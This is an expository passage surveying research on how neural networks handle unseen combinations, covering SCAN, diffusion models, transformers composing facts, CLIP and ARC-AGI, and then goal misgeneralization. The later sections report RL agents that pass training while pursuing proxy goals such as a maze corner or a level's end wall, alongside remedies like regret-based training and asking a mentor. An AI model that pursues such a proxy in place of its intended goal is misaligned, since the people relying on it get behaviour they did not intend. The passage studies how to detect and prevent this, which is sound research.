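Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, drop the assumption that the model receives the factors. Their network sees only images, which it compresses to a few numbers and then reconstructs. In one of their examples, two balls move up and down, and training never shows both in the upper half of the picture. They prove that the network's decoder, the part that turns the numbers back into an image, can produce the missing pictures correctly under these conditions:

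- The true image is a sum of separate images, one for each object, and the learned decoder has the same form.
- The true and learned maps from factors to images are smooth and reversible, and so is the part that draws each object.
- The true map is curved enough.
- The factors vary continuously, and the training support is connected, so that one can move between any two training situations without leaving it.
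- The network reconstructs the training images perfectly.

The curvature condition excludes linear maps because a linear decoder can undo any linear mixing of the factors. With a linear map, each learned number could be a blend of both balls' heights, and recombining these numbers would not recombine the balls. Connectedness matters because, if the training data fell into two separate regions, a learned number could stand for one ball's height in the first region and the other ball's height in the second.

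Lachapelle and colleagues stress that having separate internal variables for separate factors, called disentanglement, is not enough to determine the image for a new combination. Two decoders can use the same variables and agree on every training image yet disagree on new combinations, unless something restricts the form of both. The additive form they use excludes pictures in which one ball hides the other. Some recombinations of familiar parts may also not be reasonable images.

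Netanyahu and colleagues treat a new input value as a new combination of familiar parts. Suppose a learner has examples of a function for inputs between 20 and 40 and has to predict its value at 45. It can describe 45 as the anchor 30 plus the difference 15. Both are familiar, since 30 is a training input and 15 is the difference between the training inputs 22 and 37, but the pair is new. The learner trains on pairs of an anchor x′ and a difference Δ, and predicts with a sum of products, each multiplying a function of Δ by a function of x′. This is the rule from the café with two products. A sine wave has this form, since sin(x′ + Δ) = sin x′ cos Δ + cos x′ sin Δ.

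Their theorem requires the training pairs to cover the table in blocks, leaving out only the block where familiar differences meet familiar anchors for the first time. The true function must also be a bounded sum of such products, and the covered block must be informative enough to tell the products apart, which the multiplicative prices in the café were not. If the training error is low enough, the test error is at most κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴) times the training error, where κ measures how unevenly training covers the pairs, M bounds the function's values, and σ measures how informative the covered block is. This factor can be large, for example 4,100 when κ = 2 and M = 2σ.

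The method extrapolates only about one training-range width past the edge of that range, because larger differences between inputs never occur in training. It worked well on periodic functions and much less well on polynomials. Netanyahu and colleagues attribute the success on periodic functions to their repeating structure, which keeps the number of products small. But a quadratic also splits into few products, since (x′ + Δ)² = x′² + 2x′Δ + Δ². So training may not produce a suitable rule even when one exists.

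For classifiers, Mahajan and colleagues apply the café's formula to the logarithms of probabilities. Suppose there are four clusters of points, centred on (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the last is missing from training. Up to a constant, its log density equals the sum of its two neighbours' log densities minus that of the opposite cluster. If the true and learned densities both have this additive form and agree on the training combinations, they agree on the entire affine hull of those combinations. Turning the densities into a classifier also requires the frequency of each combination in the test data, which Mahajan and colleagues assume to be uniform when it is unknown. An ordinary classifier trained on the three clusters assigns zero probability to the fourth, even though the data determine where it is.

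### The rule that a standard learner uses

A learner with no built-in rule still gives some answer for combinations it has not seen. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analyze these answers for kernel models, which compute fixed features of their input and learn only how to weight them. Kernel models approximate some very wide neural networks. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many factors the inputs share. They prove that the model's answer is then a sum of values, one for each factor or group of factors that the input shares with some training example.

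With two factors, the model can learn any value for a pair it has seen, because it can store a separate number for that pair. It has no such number for an unseen pair, so it predicts the sum of one value for each factor. It does this even when the values it memorized for seen pairs are not additive.

Such a model therefore cannot solve some tasks. Suppose A and B belong to one group and D and E to another, and the model must answer +1 for pairs from the same group and −1 for pairs from different groups. If all four pairs are new, its answers must satisfy f(A, B) + f(D, E) = f(A, E) + f(D, B), because both sides add up the same four values. The correct answers would make the left side 2 and the right side −2.

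When inputs have three factors, a model can also use what it learns about pairs of factors. In one task, the context determines whether an object's category depends on its shape or its colour. Training covers every context with every shape and with every colour, so the model can store a value for each of these pairs. Adding the two values that apply then gives the right answer for new pairings of shape and colour.

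Yet a kernel model can also go wrong when its form allows the right answer. In an addition task with values from −4 to 4, training included only the pairs in which one of the numbers was 0. The additive rule determines all the other sums, but training spreads weight over all the available features, including those that represent specific pairs and are useless for new ones. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's example, the model's answers for new pairs shrink to two thirds of the correct value, so it answers 4 for 4 + 2. Training on more rows and columns of the addition table reduces this error. The formula for the error doesn't depend on whether the new numbers lie inside or outside the range of those rows and columns. Deep networks they trained on images showed a similar shrinkage.

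In the context task, training can leave out every object whose shape indicates category 2 and whose colour indicates category 1. Among the remaining objects, the context alone predicts the category two thirds of the time. A model that relies on this shortcut gets every left-out object wrong, because their correct category is always the opposite of the one the context predicts. Each kernel model scored either 0% or 100% on these objects, depending on how strongly its features represented single factors, pairs and whole combinations.

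### Coverage and the right rule

These guarantees all require the training data to cover the parts. The data must include at least every value of every factor, with enough links between the values, and every group of factors that interacts. The learner must also have the right rule for combining the parts before it sees the new case, whether that rule is addition, laying one picture over another, or a short sum of products. A stricter rule needs less coverage but causes larger errors if it is wrong.

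Data can refute a rule but can't establish that it holds for unseen combinations. If the customer learns that a medium coffee costs 4, that price refutes the multiplicative rule, but the customer still couldn't tell whether large chocolate alone carries a surcharge.

A designer may set the rule for combining parts, as when sprites are overlaid, or the rule may come from the learned features. Uselis and colleagues ask what those features must be like if simple classifiers trained on them are to succeed on every combination. They assume fixed features, factors with two values, a linear classifier for each factor that gradient descent trains on a standard loss, and predictions that stay the same whichever valid training set is used. A valid set contains either just over half of all combinations or a baseline plus one change to each factor. They prove that the features must then be a sum of one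 vector per factor, and that changing different factors must shift the features in directions at right angles to each other. For example, turning an object red must shift the features in the same way whether it is a cube or a ball, without affecting the score for shape. They find that the features of current image models follow this additive rule only in part. Language models are not given the factors. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), generalization to new combinations of reasoning steps depends on whether training recovers the hidden modules behind those steps.

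The same gap can affect a system's goals. Suppose the mouse trains in small mazes with the cheese anywhere and in large mazes with the cheese always in the top-left corner. Both "go to the cheese" and "go to the cheese in small mazes and to the corner in large ones" fit all of its training. The second goal includes an interaction between maze size and what to pursue, and no training maze shows whether that interaction is there.

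## How well trained networks handle new combinations

The café customer can price a large chocolate only by assuming a rule, for example that the charges add. Nobody gives a network such a rule, so researchers find out which one it has learned by withholding some combinations from training and testing the network on them. Results range from nearly perfect to zero, sometimes for networks of the same design.

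### A verb that training showed only on its own

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built SCAN, a miniature language of commands that a network must translate into sequences of actions. "Jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump, and "jump thrice" becomes three jumps. The language has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands, and anyone who knows what each word does can work out the actions for every command.

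They trained 180 versions of the recurrent network, a type that reads a sentence one word at a time, five times each. The table gives the best version's average accuracy on the commands left out of training.

| Commands left out of training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| All commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations that include "turn left" | 90.3% |
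| All combinations that include "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, the network still trained on the bare command ("jump") and on every combination of the other verbs. The bare command made up about 10% of the training presentations.

The network needed few examples to succeed on random commands. Training on 4% of the commands gave about 93% accuracy, and training on 2% gave about 54%. But most commands join two shorter ones with "and" or "after", and even the 2% sample contained every shorter command that the test required, eight times on average, so the network mostly had to join halves it had seen in training.

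During training, the network often produced the left turn from "turn left" within longer sequences, because commands such as "walk left" also require it. But it produced a jump only in response to the single word "jump". Its internal vectors reflect this difference. The command closest to "run" was "look", with a cosine similarity of 0.73, while the closest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, so the network had not learned that jumping and running are the same kind of action.

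Adding combinations of "jump" to the training data gradually raised accuracy on the rest, to 38.3% with eight combinations, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A person who understands "run twice" needs no examples of "jump twice". Even the good result for "turn left" doesn't seem to come from a learned rule, since one network handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

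By the probability definition, these results are unsurprising, because the withheld commands had zero probability in training. Lake and Baroni anticipate this objection and answer that the training data contain enough evidence for the rules, and that the test commands would look much like the training ones to a learner that had extracted the rules. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes follow-up work in which convolutional networks did better on SCAN than recurrent ones but still made unsystematic errors.

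Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept a standard architecture but changed the training. They trained the network on a changing stream of compositional tasks, so that training rewarded the skill of combining parts. Of the seven models they compared with people, only this one matched both how systematic and how flexible human answers were. The result is evidence against the old claim that neural networks cannot be systematic. It doesn't show that a network becomes systematic without practice in combining things, and each new task from the stream is still the same kind of task the network practiced in training.

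### Drawing a small blue triangle

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, tracked diffusion models during training to see when they first generate new combinations. Each image showed one circle or triangle, either red or blue and either large or small. The models were trained on four of the eight combinations, a large red circle and the three that differ from it in one factor. These four would be enough to determine the other four under an additive rule. (The paper's printed lists of combinations contain slips, and only the versions given here fit its distances and captions.)

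The model learned the training combinations first, then those one change away from a training example. The small blue triangle, two changes away, appeared last and rather abruptly, around the fortieth pass through the data. Colour caused the delay. Most of the training pictures were red, and the model kept drawing red shapes long after it had learned sizes and outlines.

Okawa and colleagues explain the abruptness by how they score a picture. They multiply the probabilities that its shape, colour and size are each right, so one missing ability keeps the score low. In their simplified model, the network has a fixed chance of learning each ability at every step and never forgets one. If that chance is 1%, the network needs 230 steps to have a 90% chance of having learned a given ability, 335 steps for all three and 454 for all ten if there are ten. Adding more parts to a combination delays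 learning it only a little, but makes the change more abrupt.

Some of the suddenness comes from scoring by the product of the three probabilities, since their average climbs smoothly over the same training run. But the product seems the better measure of what a user would notice, because someone who asks for a small blue triangle has no use for a small red one.

The more worrying result concerns a different set of four: a large red circle, a large red triangle, a large blue circle and a small blue triangle. Every value of every factor occurs, but the only small shape is a triangle. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. The data were sufficient for an additive rule that would have produced small circles. Under that rule, the code for a small red circle equals the code for the small blue triangle, minus the codes for the large red triangle and the large blue circle,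 plus twice the code for the large red circle. The network instead learned a rule in which "small" partly meant "triangle".

Further training didn't fix this. When the researchers added large blue triangles, the model went on drawing small triangles in place of circles. When they added the missing small circles, the new examples overwrote what it had learned. These are tiny models, and Okawa and colleagues warn against applying the findings directly to large ones. But an experiment on photographs of faces, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the factors, showed roughly the same order of learning.

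The order also appears when the parts are nested. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) reports that diffusion models with limited training produce text and images that are coherent locally but not globally, and that the coherent stretches grow with more data and more training.

### Two facts in a row

Language models face a version of the "jump" problem when combining facts. A model that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should be able to give the birth year of Barack's wife without having seen that question. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained a small transformer, the architecture of current language models, on invented facts about 2,000 entities, with 20 facts for each, or 40,000 in all.

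The model trained on every fact individually. It also trained on some of the two-step questions that can be built from 95% of the facts. The other 5% never appeared in a two-step question during training, just as "jump" never appeared in a longer command. Wang and colleagues then tested the model on unseen two-step questions built from each group of facts.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered over 99% of its training questions correctly but at most 9.2% of the unseen questions about ordinary facts. After roughly 50 times as many steps, accuracy on those unseen questions was almost perfect, a delayed improvement called grokking. Accuracy on questions built from the set-aside facts was still zero after two million steps.

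By altering the network's internal activity and watching what changed, Wang and colleagues traced how it produced its answers:

1. The lower layers look up the first fact and pass on the intermediate entity (Michelle).
2. The upper layers look up the second fact, starting from that entity.
3. Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact that serves as a second step.
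4. Training never used the set-aside facts as second steps, so it gave the network no reason to store them there.

With the set-aside facts, the model still found the intermediate entity. It had also stored the birth year, but in earlier layers, which had already run by the time it found that entity.

The same kind of transformer succeeded on a task that looks just as hard, comparing two entities on some attribute, such as age. Some facts again appeared in training only by themselves, and the model learned to answer questions about these too, again only after very long training. Neither lookup in a comparison depends on the result of the other, so the network did both in parallel in the same lower layers, where every fact was stored.

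Both tests combine two familiar facts in a way that never appeared in training. They differ in whether the network, at the point where it needs a fact, can access the place where training stored it. Describing the inputs as new combinations would not capture this difference.

### Many modules, few training tasks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, asked whether plain networks improve on new combinations when both the data and the network grow. They built tasks from a set of modules, each a matrix of weights. For each task, a weighted sum of several modules gives the weights of a small network. The learner receives an input and a description of the task, and must reproduce the small network's output.

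The number of possible tasks grows quickly with the number of modules. There are 8,008 ways to choose six modules out of 16 and 906,192 ways to choose six out of 32, before counting the strengths. The number of training tasks the learner needed grew much more slowly. Larger learners also did better on the withheld tasks, even though a larger network has more room to memorize its training tasks one by one.

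A theorem in the paper suggests why the network didn't memorize the tasks. A plain network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons that grows linearly with the number of modules, while memorizing every task takes a number that grows exponentially. With many modules, the general solution therefore needs far fewer neurons. The theorem proves only that such a network exists, and Redhardt and colleagues leave open when training is guaranteed to find it.

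How the task was described to the network made little difference. The experimenters compared six kinds of description, from a plain list of modules to a handful of worked examples, on tasks that each combined three of 16 modules. The networks explained 95% to 100% of the variation in the withheld tasks' outputs. In networks that succeeded, a simple linear readout of the internal activity could identify which modules a task used, and networks failed where the readout failed. Four image generators showed a looser version of this pattern on prompts such as a panda with melons for eyes in a Hawaiian shirt.

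The good results depend on which tasks the training set contains. Redhardt and colleagues tried several ways of spoiling it:

- If a module never appears in training, the network generally fails on tasks that contain it.
- If the modules fall into groups that never mix, the network does badly on tasks that mix them. This is the café's broken chain again, and the paper proves that no learner can get round it.
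- If a few modules are rare, accuracy drops noticeably.
- If a few modules are much more common than the rest, nothing bad happens.

Imbalance as such is therefore harmless as long as no module is too rare to learn.

They also repeated the experiments with reward functions as the modules. An agent in a grid world had to behave well under a new mixture of rewards that it had encountered separately, and the findings were the same. So a network can learn to pursue unseen mixtures of familiar rewards, at least when it is given information about which mixture applies, which the mouse never receives.

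### Common objects in rare pairs

Although nobody controls which combinations appear in web data, researchers can count them. Two studies did this for CLIP, which matches images to captions, and their results seem at first to disagree.

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on two standard collections of captioned photographs. They kept the examples whose objects had each appeared in CLIP's training data but never all together. CLIP was about as good at finding the right photograph for a caption with these examples as with combinations it had seen, and only somewhat worse at finding the right caption for a photograph.

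The frequency of the individual objects in the training images predicted the model's success. The measure was the geometric mean of the frequencies, which for two objects is the square root of their product. If one object occurs in a million training images and the other in 100, the geometric mean is 10,000, so one rare object lowers it sharply. Recall rose steadily with this mean across architectures, model sizes and training sets. This suggests that the rarest object limits recall, and that whether the objects appeared together in training hardly matters.

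In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) controlled for the rarity of individual words and studied how often pairs of words occur together, using pointwise mutual information. If two words each occur in 1% of captions, they would appear together by chance in 0.01% of captions. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the ratio of the actual rate to this expected rate, so it is low for two common words that seldom appear together. Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each showing an object from one of ImageNet's classes alongside something else, and tested whether CLIP could name the ImageNet object.

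Accuracy rose with the pair's mutual information, with a correlation of 0.97. It was 14 percentage points lower for the least associated 5% of pairs than for the most associated 5%, a relative drop of 30%. Generated images of unusual pairs might be of lower quality, so Qu and Xie also pasted a small image of a companion object onto real photographs. The correlation fell to 0.75, but the gap was still 10 points. Question-answering models built on CLIP showed a similar correlation.

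Fine-tuning CLIP on such pasted images shrank the gap on new pasted images from 10 points to 1, but barely changed the gap on the generated ones. The training helped the network with pasted objects but not with unusual combinations in general.

The disagreement between the two papers is smaller than it looks. A search for a photograph with a dog and a kettle can succeed by matching the dog and the kettle separately, and Wiedemer and colleagues had this in mind when they chose the geometric mean. They expect less predictable results for tasks that depend on how the parts relate, such as identifying which of several objects has which attribute. Their combinations are also new only as complete sets, so every pair of objects in a photograph of four may have appeared together before. Ranking the right image among the top ten candidates is also an easier test than picking the main object's label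 from a thousand, where an unusual accompanying object is more likely to cause an error.

A rare combination of common parts should lower the accuracy of a model like CLIP by roughly 10 to 14 points, as in these tests, but not make it collapse. The number of different combinations a part has appeared in seems to matter more than how often it occurs. CLIP's objects had appeared in many different settings. "Jump" was common in SCAN's training data but appeared in only one setting, and the network's accuracy collapsed.

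### Puzzles designed to be new

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test directly how solvers handle novelty. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to another grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle but draw on a limited set of basic ideas. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, calls these ideas Core Knowledge priors and says the public training puzzles are intended to expose solvers to all of them. A test puzzle is therefore meant to be a new combination of familiar ideas.

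Scores on ARC-AGI-2, the second and harder set, rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. ARC Prize reported a best score of 24% in its 2025 competition, which limited how much each entry could spend on computing. ARC-AGI-3, the newest set, replaces the static grids with interactive environments that the solver has to explore. The table shows some recent entries in ARC Prize's *Results*.

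| Model and date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (17 November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small (5 November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (17 October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

Some of the rise almost certainly comes from training on similar puzzles. The public puzzles share the format of the test puzzles, and anyone can train on them or generate more in the same style. The 120 "semi-private" test puzzles have also passed through companies' commercial interfaces, and *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges some risk that they have leaked.

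In the bottom two rows of the table, both models solve about four in five puzzles on ARC-AGI-2 and almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3. Practice on grid puzzles would produce this gap, but so would a weaker model if ARC-AGI-3 simply demands longer chains of exploration and planning, so the scores don't show which explanation is right.

Practice on static grids cannot fully explain the results in the top three rows, since those models also master the interactive format. Two earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on that format, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. However, the developers of the later models could study the format before building them. Every score earned after a benchmark's release therefore reflects both the ability to handle novelty and preparation for that benchmark.

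Preparation can also happen outside the model. ARC-AGI-3 runs through a harness, the software that feeds the model its observations and carries information from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two harnesses, one that carries forward notes the model selects and another that preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet objects to harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general-purpose settings open to every customer. That seems a sensible rule for a fair contest, but it doesn't cover what a developer puts into the training data.

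A direct answer would need something like the deletion experiment on CLIP's drawings. Researchers would train a model without anything resembling ARC puzzles and measure how much its score drops. From the scores alone, we can conclude only that current systems can solve individual puzzles they have never seen, of a kind they may have practised extensively.

### Coverage, scale and reuse

Scale helped Redhardt's networks because their training tasks covered every module and linked them. It helps much less without such tasks. When Wang and colleagues enlarged their set of facts but kept the proportion of two-step questions the same, accuracy on the set-aside facts stayed at zero, and larger transformers showed the same pattern. Raising the proportion of two-step questions sped up learning. With 18 two-step questions for each fact, the model reached 96.7% on unseen questions about ordinary facts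 before it had finished fitting its training data.

Making CLIP larger barely reduced its trouble with odd pairs either. Among the four models that Qu and Xie compared, all trained on the same 400 million images, the gap was 14.8 points in the smallest and 13.4 in the largest. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separately varied the amount of data, the diversity of concepts and the share of combinations covered. They found that diversity, not the amount of data alone, drove success on new combinations. More data from the same source mostly repeats already common combinations.

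Some reported successes may not involve combining anything. If a test asks a model to reverse a list and then sort it, a model that has learned only to sort will pass, because the two tasks have the same answer. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies sequences of modules and concludes that many positive results, at least for what it calls direct models, may be artifacts of benchmark design. An unseen sequence can differ from the training sequences by an unknown amount, and may be equivalent to one of them.

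An architecture can reduce the coverage a network needs by reusing weights. If the upper layers of Wang's transformer shared their weights with the lower ones, a fact stored once would be available for both steps. Wang and colleagues tried a version of this, and it improved accuracy on the set-aside facts. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) likewise reports that standard transformers fail to compose facts learned separately, while ones that share weights between layers can answer unseen cases after very long training. When the researchers gave such a trained network new facts, however, its reasoning circuit did not carry over as well as they had expected.

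Sharing weights isn't enough. The recurrent networks tested on SCAN apply the same weights to every word, but they still failed on commands like "jump twice", because the computation for "twice" worked on vectors like those for "run" and "walk", and the vector for "jump" was far from them. Reusing a computation helps only if the new part is represented in a form that the computation already handles.

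A standard transformer can get a similar benefit by writing its steps down. Once "Michelle" is part of the text, finding her birth year is a first step again, and the lower layers hold that fact. Wang and colleagues deliberately studied answers without written steps, so their score of zero applies only to that setting. A model that writes its steps down could well succeed with the same facts.

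## Situations that separate the intended goal from a proxy

A mouse that can handle any combination of walls, starting point and maze size will find its way through new mazes whether it has learned to go to the cheese or to the corner. Only mazes where the two goals require different moves can show which goal it has learned or be used to correct the wrong one.

### Which mazes separate two goals

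Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat a goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns points to what the mouse does. The true goal gives a point for reaching the cheese and the proxy goal gives a point for reaching the top-left corner, though only the true goal ever supplies the reward in training. The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for slightly less, so the best policy (rule for choosing moves) under either goal takes the shortest route. They classify each maze by comparing the best policies for the two goals:

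- A maze is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal.
- A maze is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than a fixed amount, C.

Mazes with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing. So are mazes where walls completely block off the cheese, because no mouse can get a reward there, whether or not it runs to the corner. The remaining mazes are distinguishing.

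The words "some policy" in the definition matter when the cheese lies on the only path to the corner. An episode ends when the mouse eats the cheese, so no mouse can reach that corner, and under the proxy goal standing still is as good as any other behavior. The definition therefore counts the maze as distinguishing, although training in it would not change the goal of a mouse that heads for the corner. This is why the category's full name includes the word "possibly".

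### What nearly perfect training allows

The existence theorem about mice that pass training and pursue the corner in deployment also shows how much return such a mouse can lose. Suppose that a perfect mouse earns 1 in every maze, that 1% of training mazes distinguish the intended goal from the corner, and that training accepts any average return within 0.02 of the best. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages at least 0.99, so it passes. If 95% of deployment mazes distinguish the two goals, its average in deployment can fall to 0.05.

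In general, let β be the share of distinguishing mazes in deployment and ε the slack in training. If distinguishing mazes make up a share of training no larger than ε, some policy that passes training falls short of the best true return in deployment by more than β times C.

The theorem does not cover larger shares, but the arithmetic behind the density-ratio bound still applies to them. With a slack of 0.02, a mouse can fail in half of the distinguishing mazes and still pass if those mazes make up 4% of training, or in a fifth of them if they make up 10%. The risk falls gradually as the share grows.

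### Training for the worst case

Since a good average allows rare failures, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose judging a policy by its worst case. A policy's regret in a maze is the best possible return there minus the return the policy earns. Their objective, minimax expected regret, looks for the policy with the smallest regret when an adversary chooses the mix of mazes to make that regret as large as possible. Their second theorem states that any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best true return in deployment, whatever the deployment mix. The proof takes three steps:

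1. The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy can be perfect in every maze at once. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. A policy within 0.02 of that optimum has a regret of at most 0.02 on the mix that the adversary chooses.
3. The adversary chooses the worst mix there is, so the policy's regret on the deployment mix is at most 0.02 too.

The mouse that always runs to the corner fails this test. Its regret is up to 1 in mazes where the cheese has moved, and the adversary would choose only such mazes.

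A slack of 0.02 is a much stronger condition here than in the first theorem, because the adversary may put all its weight on one maze. The policy must therefore come within 0.02 of perfect in every maze. The theorem shows what follows if training achieves this, but not that training can achieve it. It also shows the converse, that any policy within ε of the best return under every possible mix of mazes satisfies the worst-case objective.

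The guarantee weakens if the adversary is imperfect, in proportion to how far it falls short of the worst mix. It also weakens if the mouse can't see everything. Suppose two mazes look the same to the mouse but require opposite moves. No policy can have zero regret in both, and nothing in training pushes regret in other mazes below the level that is unavoidable in these two.

The adversary needs to maximize regret, because one that minimized the mouse's return would choose mazes where walls shut off the cheese. When the researchers tried minimizing return, in most runs about 80% of the mazes the adversary kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes, and the resulting mice did badly even with the cheese in its usual corner. Regret in an unsolvable maze is zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing one.

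### Three environments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three environments, each a 13 by 13 grid with walls in about a quarter of the cells.

| Environment | Most training mazes | Distinguishing mazes | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing mazes that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese in a random place | Reach the corner | About 10% |
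| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the third environment, each chest takes one key to open and only chests earn reward. Collecting every key is sensible when keys are scarce, but with ten keys and three chests, the mouse wastes time on keys it will never use.

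Ordinary training draws mazes at the generator's frequencies, but the researchers varied the share of distinguishing mazes from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They then tested the mice on mazes from the distinguishing generator. Mice trained with smaller shares than those in the table misgeneralized. They still did well in ordinary mazes, and in the test mazes they reached the corner or the dish, or collected surplus keys, so they had lost the intended goal but not their skills.

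Training in Cheese in the Corner lasted 200 million steps, with a fresh batch of 256 mazes every 32,768 steps, or about 1.6 million mazes in total. If the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of them, the mouse encountered about 16,000 such mazes and still learned to run to the corner.

The regret-based methods keep a store of 4,096 mazes with high estimated regret and train on those mazes more often. The simpler method, PLR, can only store mazes that the generator has produced. ACCEL also makes altered copies of stored mazes, for example by adding a wall. In the main experiments these alterations never moved the cheese relative to the corner or the dish, so ACCEL could produce more distinguishing mazes only by altering ones already in the store.

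With one exception described below, both methods succeeded with fewer distinguishing mazes than ordinary training needed. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based versions learned the right goal when 1% of the mazes were distinguishing. The best version, ACCEL with exact regret values, worked in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to one in 100,000.

Exact regret requires knowing the best possible return in each maze, which the researchers computed with an algorithm that solves the maze. Most real tasks have no such algorithm, so in practice regret is estimated as the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that maze minus its current average. This estimate failed in Keys and Chests. With only three chests to find, an agent seldom achieves a high return by luck, so the estimated best return stays low, and so does the estimated regret. ACCEL with this estimate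 did worse than ordinary training, apparently because its greater freedom let it follow the bad estimates further.

Even when the regret-based methods succeeded on average, the mice did not always fully learn the goal. The researchers tested individual mice in 122 copies of one maze, each with the cheese in a different cell, and found some cells where a mouse missed the cheese.

### More varied training in other experiments

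Earlier experiments also found that a modest amount of the right variety in training helps. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

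They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of levels. Changing 2% of levels made the agents pursue the coin far more reliably, and changing more helped further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later describe this as preventing goal misgeneralization, which is slightly stronger than the original claim that it "greatly improved" the results. CoinRun may need fewer such levels than the corner maze because an agent that runs right sometimes hits a misplaced coin by accident and gets the reward, whereas a mouse heading for the corner seldom runs into the cheese.

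In the same study, some kinds of variety helped less than others. The cheese appeared at random within a block of cells around the maze's upper right corner, and the block was larger in each successive experiment. As the block grew, the agent performed better with the cheese anywhere in the maze. But it kept relying on location until the block was quite large, even though the corner was an imperfect guide to the cheese.

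CoinRun also shows how hard it is to say which proxy an agent has learned. "Move right" and "go to the wall at the end" fit the agent's behaviour equally well in ordinary levels, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. But the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The agent's behaviour and the critic's estimates therefore matched different proxies, and neither depended much on the coin.

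Shah and colleagues used the same remedy for the agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes instead of 25-step ones encountered situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on episodes of 200 steps, the length used in the test. The agent trained on 25-step episodes fell between the extremes, collecting more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have. The longer episodes made situations where shields were useless common in training, without changing the reward or adding new objects.

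### Does unfamiliarity give a warning?

If training can't include enough distinguishing situations, a system could instead ask for help when it detects an unfamiliar situation during use. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their agent had trained with the coin at the right-hand end. Whenever it asked for help, a mentor agent trained with the coin in random places chose its move.

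At first, the agent asked for help when it was unsure of its next move, according to one of five measures of uncertainty, such as the probability of its preferred move. All five did better than no help, with little difference between them. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the far wall and found no coin there, and rarely as it passed the misplaced coin, which was the only thing that had changed.

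For each measure of uncertainty, the threshold for asking was set so that a given percentage of training steps would cross it. In the test levels, almost exactly the same percentage of steps crossed it. So, over all steps, the agent was no more uncertain with the coin in the wrong place than with the coin in the right one.

Next they tried an anomaly detector, a separate model that learns what normal inputs look like. It worked better on the agent's internal features than on the raw images, where the coin takes up only a few pixels, and both versions beat the uncertainty measures. Getting help was useful, but using signals of unfamiliarity to decide when to ask for it was no better than asking at random moments. Random asking clearly beat the uncertainty measures and did about as well as the anomaly detector.

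To see whether a better rule was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies to decide when to ask, using the test levels themselves, which would not be available in practice. Both did far better than random asking. The policy given the raw images asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The policy given only the agent's features asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not. It asked mostly near ledges, which is useful whether or not there is a coin.

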